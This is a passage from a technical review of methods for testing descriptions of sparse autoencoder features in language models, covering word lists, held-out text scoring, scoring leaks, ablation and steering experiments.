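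Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if the neuron fired on at least 80% of its target images, regardless of the rate on other images. Twenty labels passed, including "building", although that neuron also fired on almost three-quarters of the other images. When they then compared activations on held-out images, activations were significantly higher on target images for all 20 labels except "building". But a neuron can show a significant difference and still be far from specific. The neuron for central reservations passed this second test easily while firing on 85% of the other images.

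Dalal and colleagues report these rates as the share of images that activated a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, but the figures fit a threshold of zero much better. For the crosswalk neuron, 80% of the maximum is 8.72. In the final set, 91% of target images reportedly reached that level, but the median for all target images was only 4.13. "Confirmed" therefore probably means that a neuron responded to most target images, however weakly.

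Keyword searches also give the tester less control over the examples. An earlier version of the work, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), reports that a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name, and a search for "base" returned images ranging from bed frames to military bases. The researchers kept these results unfiltered. In the later study, many of the crosswalk images that the neuron missed were computer-generated, whereas the network had learned from photographs. A tester therefore has to look at the images before attributing a low target rate to the neuron.

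### How much depends on the choice of words

The main objection to drawing a list from a description is that two testers will draw different lists. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions that Huang and colleagues examined contain the phrase "related to". They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers Italian food in general, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A list of toppings and a list of pasta dishes could give opposite results for the same neuron.

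The best evidence on this problem comes from research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. To measure social bias in a body of text, researchers train embeddings on it, choose a set of seed words for a group, and calculate how close those words are to, for example, unpleasant words. Seed words have the same role as the concept words in a word-list test. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers and examined how much the results depended on them.

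One experiment used six published seed sets, or lists of words, for women to compare two collections of book reviews, one of romance novels and one of history and biography. It measured in which collection the words for women were closer to unpleasant words. With some sets, the two collections hardly differed, but with others the difference was large, so a researcher's conclusion would have depended on which set they picked. Four of the six sets had "woman" among their first few words, but another began with "baker, counselor, nanny, librarians, socialite".

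Some sets also contained a second concept. A set for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so it measured gender as well as housework. A set for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", which built in a stereotype. The same could happen in a word-list test. A feature for body weight would fire on part of such an ugliness list and seem to respond weakly to ugliness.

Antoniak and Mimno also studied pairs of seed sets, which researchers use to define a contrast such as male and female. They generated many artificial pairs and measured how well a single direction in the embeddings captured the differences between the two sets. In a collection of Wikipedia articles, the direction captured less when the two sets were more similar (correlation −0.67). This suggests that control words close to the concept will usually lower a feature's score in word-list tests. Such words are still worth including,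 because "tea" is a harder and more informative control for a coffee feature than "gravel", but scores from lists with near controls are not comparable with scores from lists with distant ones.

van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the study, writing all the code themselves because the original code was not public. They confirmed that different seed sets for women gave very different results. The effect of similarity appeared in the Wikipedia and New York Times articles, but was almost absent or slightly reversed in the two collections of book reviews. The choice of words clearly matters, but a rule that predicts its effect in one body of text may fail in another.

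These studies measured distances between embeddings, not whether a feature fires, so the size of the effect may differ for features. But the same sensitivity to individual words appears in Huang and colleagues' results. Their neuron for colour words fired in a sentence about shades of violet and pink, but not on "magenta".

### Inflections and word frequency

Even when testers agree on a concept, they have to decide which forms of a word belong to it. The notation of Boggust and colleagues specifies these forms explicitly. It can also restrict a word to a context, so that "Green Party" fits a description but "green apple" does not. An ordinary description rarely specifies the forms or contexts, so the tester should write down these decisions before running the test.

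Twenty strings made from five verbs in four forms each provide evidence closer to that of five independent trials than of twenty. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that features often respond to several forms of one word, and they merge these into the dictionary form when they write a description. Merging is reasonable for a description, but in a test it could hide the fact that a feature fires only on plurals. It is safer to test each form separately and then report results by word as well as by string.

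Word frequency creates a different problem, because a list gives every word equal weight even though some words are more common than others in ordinary text. Suppose that a feature fires on only the five most common of 20 colour words, and that these five account for 80% of all mentions of colour. Its sensitivity is 25% on the list, which measures how much of the vocabulary it covers, but 80% in text, which measures how often it will catch a colour in practice. A tester can report both figures by also calculating sensitivity with each word weighted by its frequency.

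Control words should match the concept words in frequency too. If the concept words are common nouns and the controls are rare verbs, a feature that responds to any common noun will pass the test. Antoniak and Mimno cite earlier work showing that a popular bias test needs paired seeds of similar frequency, and that a researcher could choose seeds to produce a desired result. They also cite a study in which names and pronouns gave different results, and sometimes captured age when the researchers meant to measure gender.

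### Split words and sentences

When the tokenizer splits a word, the tester needs a way to combine the values on its pieces. Huang and colleagues keep the maximum. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) describes other conventions from research on bias, such as averaging the values or using only the first piece. Using only the first piece is risky for features, because it would miss a university feature that fires on the "vard" of "Harvard". At a threshold of zero, averaging gives the same result as the maximum for SAE features, because their values are never negative and the average is positive whenever the maximum is. At higher thresholds, averaging puts words with more pieces at a disadvantage, because a value of 6 on one of three pieces and zero on the others averages only 2.

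Whether to test with bare words or sentences depends on the feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues collect candidate tokens for a feature from the model's weights, run each token through the model on its own, and keep those that make the feature fire. They argue that if a feature depends on context, no stable list of tokens can describe it. A test with bare words would score such a feature near zero, even if its description was accurate.

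The sentence around a word can affect a test's results. Bias researchers try to avoid this with templates such as "This is the ___", which should add no meaning to the inserted word. Delobelle and colleagues compared nine of these neutral templates and two deliberately non-neutral ones in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. When they measured a special token that represents the whole sentence, bias scores from different neutral templates correlated weakly and sometimes negatively, even for "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words. The results were more stable when they measured the tokens of the inserted word instead. This supports the usual practice in word-list tests of recording the feature's value only on the listed word.

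Six of the eleven templates begin with "The ___". In a model that processes text from left to right, as most current language models do, the feature would have the same value on a given word in all six. To test a feature in varied contexts, the tester has to vary what comes before the word.

Testers should also read what a language model writes for them. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 not to start a sentence with the listed word, but 3 of the 20 sentences in their published sample did. One began with "Treasure". The capital letter can change how the tokenizer handles the word, and the word has no earlier context. The same list contained "crucial" twice.

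### Documenting and comparing lists

Antoniak and Mimno consider seed words useful and probably unavoidable. They recommend that researchers trace where each set came from, since 7 of the 18 papers had re-used seeds from earlier work on bias, and a set that suits one body of text may not suit another. They also recommend defining the concept, checking the words for frequency, part of speech and similarity, and publishing the full list with the reasons for it. In one case, they could not find the complete list, and in several others they could not tell which set was used in which experiment. For a word-list test, the record should also include the sentences, the name of the model that wrote them, and the prompt.

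They also recommend comparing each set with alternatives, which is easy for features. The tester can ask several people or language models to write lists for the same description and report the range of results. If none of them wrote the description, this also reduces the overlap between the sources of the description and the list. Some of the variation will be due to chance. With 20 independent words and a true sensitivity of 64%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 21 percentage points, so results of 55% and 75% from two lists may differ only by chance. With 100 words per list, the margin falls to about 9 points.

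## The case for testing on held-out text without a list

A tester can only list the words and contexts that come to mind. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, discusses a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Someone testing the description "the word 'stop'" might write sentences about buses and traffic lights, and the feature would fire on almost none of them. A few ordinary passages where the feature fires would reveal the pattern.

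Researchers who prefer held-out text therefore take their cases from text that nobody wrote for the test. It includes idioms, rare senses and passages that convey a concept without naming it, all at their natural frequencies. They also object that a failed list test doesn't show what went wrong. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low score can come from a poor feature or a poor description, and that a single number can't separate the two. Held-out text doesn't remove this problem by itself, because most tests on it still rely on a description, but it also allows tests that don't need one.

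### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In the usual test on held-out text, a language model called the scorer reads the description and some passages and predicts where the feature fires. The tester then compares the predictions with the feature's real values.

The original scores for the GPT-2 XL neurons came from simulation, in which the scorer predicts a value for every token and the tester calculates the correlation between the predicted and real values over all the passages together. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the scorer has to get the pattern right but not the scale. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so testers usually run it on a few passages, many of them chosen from those where the feature activates most strongly.

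Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that a yes-or-no prediction is enough for most SAE features, since their values are almost always zero. In detection, the scorer predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the tester marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. A description that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so running both helps to find the fault.

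Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of each method with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions matched passages that activated the features, and compared the ratings with the scores.

| Method | What the scorer predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The value on each token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
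| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marks are on the right tokens | $676 | 0.69 |

The scoring methods that need less compute agreed with human ratings about as well as simulation did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the human ratings share a weakness with the scores. A person who sees a passage about coffee and the description "references to coffee" will rate the match highly, even if the feature also fires on the word "coffins".

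The passages should cover the whole range of the feature's activations. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 passages on which the feature did not fire. Descriptions written from the strongest examples alone were better at ruling out non-activating passages but missed more of the weakly activating ones. Descriptions written from the full range wrongly matched more non-activating passages and were sometimes too broad to be useful. Testing only on the strongest activations would have hidden this difference.

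### The choice of negatives

Negatives are passages on which the feature does not fire. They serve the same purpose as control words, and most testers choose them at random. EleutherAI warns that random negatives are a weak test of precision, and the "stop" feature is an example of this problem.

Suppose a feature fires only on "don't stop" and "won't stop", which together occur in one passage in 10,000, while "stop" occurs in other contexts in 50 passages in 10,000. A tester gives a scorer the description "the word 'stop'" and asks it to classify 100 activating passages and 100 random negatives. The scorer will accept all the activating passages, and on average only one random negative in 200 will contain "stop", so it will be right more than 99% of the time. In ordinary text, however, the feature fires on only one in 51 of the passages that contain "stop", or about 2%. The test passages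 are natural, but using equal numbers of positives and negatives discards their natural frequencies, just as a balanced word list does.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, address this with close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They found that descriptions tend to be too broad and that close negatives are better at proving them wrong. For the "stop" feature, close negatives might include "stop the car" and "the next stop". If all 100 negatives were like these, the scorer would accept every one, and its accuracy would fall from over 99% to 50% even though the feature and the description had not changed. A detection score therefore means little unless the tester also reports where the negatives came from.

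Close negatives show whether a description is too broad, but not how much this matters in practice, because they over-represent difficult cases. To estimate precision in ordinary text, a tester can have a language model find every passage in a large random sample that fits the description, then count how many activate the feature. This takes far more computation than scoring 200 passages.

Negatives can also come from passages that activate a different but similar feature. EleutherAI tried this with features whose directions were close together. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) gives a reason to do this: many features share a description. Among 722 features that experts had described by hand for an earlier study, McCann found only 235 different descriptions, with "plural nouns" used for 101 features. A description can therefore score well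 at detection without telling a researcher which feature it belongs to.

McCann proposes comparing a feature f with several similar features. For each similar feature g, the tester collects texts on which f fires and g does not, and texts on which g fires and f does not. The scorer then judges which text in each pair better fits f's description. If the description fits both features equally well, the scorer will be right about half the time. McCann did not run this test. A low score would not always mean that a description is bad, because the 101 "plural nouns" features came from two models and many layers, and some may respond to the same thing at different stages of processing.

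### The choice of corpus

Held-out text is only as varied as the corpus it comes from. The best-known demonstration of this problem predates the use of SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The concept it appears to encode depends on which text researchers search for its strongest activations.

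Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to how narrow a slice of possible English sentences a corpus covers. They found the same effect in combinations of neurons as well as single ones. Holding back some passages from the same corpus would probably not expose the problem, because those passages come from the same narrow slice. A tester should describe the feature using one corpus and test the description on others. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in vision. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, they report that different test datasets led to very different explanations.

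The corpus also determines which features a tester can study. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. Lengthening the web text passages to 1,024 tokens reduced the share that never fired from 15% to 5%. With the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. If a feature never fires in the sample, the tester has no positives to score. A word list can still test such a feature if someone has a good guess about what activates it.

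### Writing new text without a description

Detection sets contain many passages where the feature fired, but almost none where it should have fired but didn't. Such a passage can only enter the set as a negative. If one passage in 1,000 contains the concept without activating the feature, a set of 100 random negatives has less than a 10% chance of including one. If the scorer judges that this passage matches the description, the error counts against the description, even though the feature missed the concept. Detection therefore measures how well a description covers a feature's firings, but is a poor measure of how well the feature covers the concept.

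Tian and colleagues designed their sensitivity test to fill this gap. They ran 2 million tokens of text through the model and collected 15 passages that activated each feature. Ten had the strongest activations, and five were sampled at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. Each passage included the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, read the 15 passages with the activating tokens marked, then wrote ten new texts that had the same properties and varied in the same ways. The prompt did not include a description of the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it.

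The method uses no description, so a poor one can't lower the score. Tian and colleagues compare the method to testing with a perfect description, one precise enough to generate realistic examples and no broader. But the texts are not natural, so the test doesn't measure how often the concept occurs or how often the feature fires when the concept is absent.

Their main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features, and 2,061 met their criteria for inclusion. Most had high sensitivity. The 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9 were among the best in the dictionary by the usual standard, but about 6% of them, the 82 exceptions mentioned earlier, fired on at most half of their new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

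Ten texts give only a rough estimate of any one feature's sensitivity. A feature that fires on 70% of suitable texts would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 might do better in a second test. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23 lowest scores, because even a feature that fires on 50% of suitable texts would score 0.2 or lower only about 5% of the time.

The human ratings mentioned earlier tested whether the texts were at fault. They covered 102 examples, all for features with high interpretability scores. For each example, annotators saw several activating passages and one additional text, and did not know where the additional text came from.

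| Source of the text | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| New text that did not activate the feature | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
| Real activating passage | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| New text written for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

With only 24 real passages, the 95% confidence interval around 83% runs from about 63% to 95%, so the failed texts could have been noticeably worse matches than the real ones. Annotators can also overlook a pattern. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", an annotator who hasn't noticed this will think "please stop" is a perfect match. Some features with low sensitivity may therefore reliably detect something narrower than they appear to.

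Tian and colleagues also checked for copying. A new text shared a run of five or more tokens with an activating passage 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two activating passages, so GPT-4.1-mini was not simply repeating long stretches of its examples. The position of the target word was a bigger problem. About 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before it, and these texts failed more often. Eight features with high interpretability scores did not fire on any of their new texts, three of them possibly because the texts began with the target word.

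### Which features the test leaves out

The results apply only to features that passed two filters. Each feature had to have at least 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens, which removed rare features. It also had to fire on at least 90% of those passages after Tian and colleagues shortened them. Without the second filter, a feature that depends on long context would have looked insensitive only because the texts were short.

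The filters removed a larger share of features from larger SAEs. In Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs released by Google, they removed 51% of the features from SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining features were probably simpler than average. They also report that the second filter raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98 in a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs.

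Among the features that passed, those in larger dictionaries were less sensitive on average. Average sensitivity in Gemma Scope was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs with a million. The trend held when Tian and colleagues changed the cut-off for the second filter, and when they adjusted for how often features fire. They saw the same trend in seven types of smaller SAE, including one designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. However, the filtered averages they list for the smaller Gemma SAEs differ by less than one percentage point between 4,000 and 65,000 features, so the Gemma Scope results are stronger evidence.

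Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more features had higher detection and fuzzing scores, which seems to contradict this. But these scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature fires. A larger dictionary can split a concept among several features, each with a narrower pattern that is easier to describe but covers less of the original concept. A researcher who chose a dictionary by its detection score could end up with features that are worse at finding every instance of a concept.

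### Absorption as a cause of misses

Tian and colleagues name feature absorption as one cause of low sensitivity. Absorption kept a "starts with S" feature from firing on "short". It can also occur with topics, as when a mathematics feature does not fire on text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead.

A small calculation shows how much the SAE saves in this way. Let m and a be two directions of length one, at right angles to each other, that stand for mathematics and algebra. Suppose that text about algebra produces the activation m + a. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction would reproduce this with two features, each at a value of 1, so the penalty on activity would be 2α. But if the algebra feature has the direction

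(m + a)/√2

it can reproduce the activation alone, with a value of √2. The penalty is then about 1.41α, and the reproduction is just as accurate. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the mathematics feature fires on geometry and calculus but not on algebra.

The mathematics feature's activating examples would all be about mathematics, so its description would be accurate and its detection score high. Its failure on algebra would appear only when GPT-4.1-mini happened to write about algebra. Tian and colleagues did not measure how many of the misses in their data came from absorption.

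Kim and colleagues describe a less orderly version, in which two features divide a set of mathematical terms between them with no apparent boundary. Each feature looks coherent by itself, so a researcher who tests features one at a time will miss the split. Their tool shows similar features side by side so that people can compare the examples. Tian and colleagues suggest, for future work, testing a group of features together and checking whether at least one fires. This would show whether the dictionary covers the concept, although a group will also fire more often on unrelated text.

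### Scoring well without reading the description

Whatever text a tester uses, a program still has to turn it into test items. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked whether the answers are revealed by where the program cuts each passage, which tokens it marks and how it orders the items. He compared language-model scorers with simple rules he wrote, which used how an item was built but not its words or the description.

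The clearest case was fuzzing on Neuronpedia. Chen randomly sampled 500 features from an SAE for GPT-2 small and used the results of 1,001 stored tests. In each test, the scorer judged 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the published code.

The program marked activating and non-activating passages differently. In an activating passage, it marked every token whose value was at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In a non-activating passage, it marked random tokens, and the number of marks was the average number of active tokens per activating passage, rounded up. That average included tokens below the 30% threshold, so the non-activating passages had more marks, with an average of 3.6 against 1.9. Every non-activating passage in a test also had the same number of marks.

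A rule can therefore answer "yes" whenever a passage has a different number of marks from the non-activating passages. When Chen supplied the number of marks in non-activating passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating passages, so guessing gives 0.5.

A real scorer doesn't have the advantage of knowing the number. Chen also tried a rule that uses only the marks in a test and assigns "yes" to every passage with fewer marks than the largest number in that test. On 500 new features, with the analysis fixed in advance, this rule reached 0.902 and the language models reached 0.844. In 27 tests of features from Gemma 2 2B, the rule's lead was too uncertain to count as a difference.

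Other pipelines had similar leaks. Most of the stored GPT-2 passages were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so a simulator that always predicted activation on the ninth token alone would reach a correlation of 0.73. The current version of EleutherAI's software no longer centres passages by default, but it marks the same position in every non-activating passage. In OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL, each neuron's five strongest passages came first in the file. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 could not have used this clue because its input did not include the order of the file.

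The scorers did not necessarily use the clue in the data. Chen found no sign that either language model followed the number of marks. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked, which suggests that it may have relied on position. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same distribution of marks, the rules dropped to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so its success did not depend on the marks. Nobody could have known this from the original score alone.

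### Natural windows and shuffled descriptions

To avoid the position clue, Chen cut passages from ordinary text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. For each of 49 of the GPT-2 features, he took 64-token windows from web text, usually five around places where the feature fired and five at random. Predicting the same position for every feature gave a correlation of only 0.015, even with the best position chosen after seeing the results.

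He then ran simulation twice, once with each feature's own description and once with the descriptions shuffled among the features. A scorer that relies only on how the items were built would do equally well both times. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, averaged 0.194 and 0.019, so both scorers were clearly using the descriptions.

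Chen turns this into a general condition. If R is the best score that any rule reaches on the same items without the description, a score is evidence about the description only when

score(real description) > R and score(shuffled description) ≤ R

Simulation scores need one more check, because a scorer can earn credit merely by recognising which passages activate the feature, without finding the right tokens. The correlation r separates into two parts:

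r = r_w·√(1 − η²)·√(1 − η̂²) + r_b·η·η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages and r_b is the correlation between their averages. The share of variation between passages is η² for the real values and η̂² for the predictions. In the natural windows, 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from within passages, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. In OpenAI's data, predicting each passage's true average for every token in it would have scored 0.288, well above GPT-4's score.

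These findings concern the level of scores and do not show that published rankings are wrong. A leak that raises every feature's score by a similar amount leaves the order unchanged. Jev's scores on the stored GPT-2 passages and on the natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.73. A test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the position clue changed the ranking, but the test was weak. When Chen planted an artificial clue in half of the features, the test did not detect it in any of 200 trials.

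Chen could check one published comparison directly. Paulo and colleagues had reported that a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. When Chen removed the clues from the marks, the gap changed by only 0.004.

Rankings can be unreliable for other reasons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, which leaves little room to tell good dictionaries from bad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Two of its measures failed badly enough that he advises against using them, and the others varied more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed. A small gap between two dictionaries may therefore disappear on a second run.

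## The case for intervening on the feature

The tests described so far show what makes a feature fire, but not whether the rest of the model uses the feature's value. This is a real concern for SAE features, because an SAE is trained only to reproduce one layer's activations, without using the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that SAE features could in theory capture patterns in the training text that play no part in how the model works.

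Supporters of causal intervention distinguish between information a model encodes and information it uses. If a feature fires on every mention of coffee, the layer encodes that information. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the feature's value and find that the output changes too. Because SAE training doesn't use the model's output, a change that fits the feature's apparent meaning is also independent evidence that the feature is real.

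### Switching a feature off or on

Ablation sets a feature to zero and leaves everything else alone. Bricken and colleagues did this with their Arabic-script feature, 81% of whose firings were on Arabic. They ran a text through the model as far as the layer that the SAE reads, then subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations x of every token:

x′ = x − f(x)·d

Here f(x) is the feature's value and d is its direction. The researchers ran the rest of the model on x′ and checked how the probability of each actual next token had changed. In one short passage, where the feature fired on every token, ablating the feature made all the Arabic tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. The same pattern held in passages where the feature fired about half as strongly. The feature helped the model predict Arabic script, and the only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks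 that other scripts share. The effects were larger where the feature was more active.

Pinning holds a feature at a chosen value, usually a high one, while the model writes. It is a form of steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a direction to change its output. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and pinned the Arabic feature at the highest value they had observed. The new continuations fitted their interpretation that the feature represents Arabic script. Pinning complements ablation, which shows what a feature contributes where it normally fires, by showing what the feature can do elsewhere.

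### Swapping a value between two inputs

Neither method shows that a feature carries a particular piece of information, such as which year a sentence mentions. For that, Huang and colleagues use interchange intervention, in which the tester copies a neuron's value from one input into another. They explain it with the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model should complete with Y + 1. The tester runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's value, then runs it on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a form that this task depends on. For a base input b, a source input s and a neuron a, the swap succeeds when

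output(b, with a set to a(s)) = output(s)

The success rate is the share of input pairs for which this holds.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 XL with two tasks for each of six concepts. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital and putting a verb into the past tense. The concepts covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's neuron descriptions, or 27% of the total. Each task had 256 pairs of inputs, and they first checked that GPT-2 XL could do it without intervention. They then swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer, choosing them either at random, by the scores of GPT-4's descriptions for the concept, or by how selectively they fired on the concept's tokens.

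The neurons chosen by description changed the answers about as often as random ones, except for numbers, where they did better than random but still changed the answers far less often than the neurons chosen by firing. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. They conclude that someone who used the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would do about as well by picking at random.

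The neurons chosen by their firing had strong effects. In the first layer, the 20% that fired most selectively accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Choosing neurons that fire on concept tokens and not on others is essentially a word-list test, so the test did find neurons that mattered here, and the problem was the descriptions. However, the researchers selected and tested these neurons on the same inputs, and the top 20% is still hundreds of neurons.

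### Word lists on the output side

In a steering experiment, the researcher has to decide whether the output now expresses the concept. The simplest way is to count words from a list, but this reintroduces the problems with word lists.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, take the list from the feature. Using a method called the logit lens, they multiply the feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's activations into next-token scores, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. They measure steering success as the average number of these tokens in the texts the steered model writes. Nobody has to choose the words, but the test is partly circular, because a feature whose weights push directly towards "hair" gets credit whenever the model writes "hair".

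One of their features does this. At a moderate strength, the model continued "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it repeated "hair" over and over, producing many more listed words but no meaningful text about hair. To exclude such cases, Arad and colleagues discard strengths that produce more than three listed tokens per text, and divide the count by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text. These corrections catch repetition, but not a feature that adds a listed word to fluent text about something else.

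In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) build their word lists from examples. GPT-4.1-mini completed each of 304 openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once for each of 50 concepts and once neutrally. A concept's list contains every token that appears in its training completions but never in the neutral ones, and the score is the total probability the model gives to those tokens. This method finds related words that a tester would not think of, but it also picks up unrelated words by chance. With 243 training completions per concept, an unrelated word that occurs in one sentence in 350 has more than a 20% chance of getting onto the list.

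With either kind of list, a feature can pass by promoting words without representing the concept. For example, Ronge and colleagues suppressed the supposed coffee feature, which responds to the token "coff", and gave Llama 3.1 the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered model avoided that word and used related ones, such as "casket". Someone counting only the word "coffin" would have wrongly concluded that the intervention had removed the concept.

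A word count can also miss an effect. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026), researchers steered two models towards concepts such as "desert" while the models wrote about unrelated objects, such as a piano. Across 12 objects, this added at most two keyword hits. But when the researchers asked the models whether each object is found in the desert, steering changed the answer from no to yes for at least 11 of the 12. The researchers had built the steering directions from the models' answers to similar questions, so part of the effect may be a push towards the word "yes".

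### Do interpretable features steer well?

Arad and colleagues gave two scores to each of 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in its 20-token list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes the highest-ranked token on that list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Few features scored highly on both. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed.

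One early feature fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, so it would probably do well on a word-list test. When Arad and colleagues turned it up, the model didn't write about anything primary, but at a high strength it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Arad and colleagues count this as a failure to steer, but it is evidence that the model uses the feature. The feature seems to carry information about the word the model has just read, which later layers use to predict the word that usually follows. A feature with a low output score can therefore still have a causal role.

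Arad and colleagues also tested features on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates how well the steered text expresses the concept and follows instructions, and how fluent it is. The combined score runs from 0 to 2. When they left out features with output scores below 0.1, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The filter identifies many features that steer badly, but it doesn't make any feature steer better.

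Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE's interpretability score was the average detection accuracy of its features' descriptions on held-out text. Its steering score came from AxBench, using 100 features per SAE. The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time.

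Some of this link may come from sparsity. Among SAEs with the same sparsity, the average correlation was only 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and −0.22 among those with about 520.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. This more than doubled the average steering score for each model. The gain had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.07). They interpret this as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness among the best steering features. But they measured the gain as a percentage of each SAE's original score, so SAEs that steered badly at first could more easily show a large gain. We can't tell from this correlation whether the more interpretable SAEs still steered better after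 selection.

Comparisons of individual directions also show that the best direction for detecting a concept is rarely the best for controlling it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the directions that best detect and best change truthfulness or sentiment, and found that the two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that choosing the SAE features whose activations best track a behaviour is not the best way to find those that steer it.

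### How fragile steering is

Ronge and colleagues tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs and confirmed that it can work. With a feature for coffee at strength 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita". Other features behaved less predictably.

| Description of the feature | Prompt | Unsteered answer | Steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
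| Tennis and related terms | My favorite sport is | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | Margarita | Coffee at strength 5, tea at 6, tea with faulty syntax at 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | Hummingbird | American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10 |

The right strength also varied between features. The coffee feature needed only 2, while one for sadness worked at 10 and one for phrases like "would have" worked at 15. Testing every feature at the same strength would therefore miss some effects and break the output in other cases.

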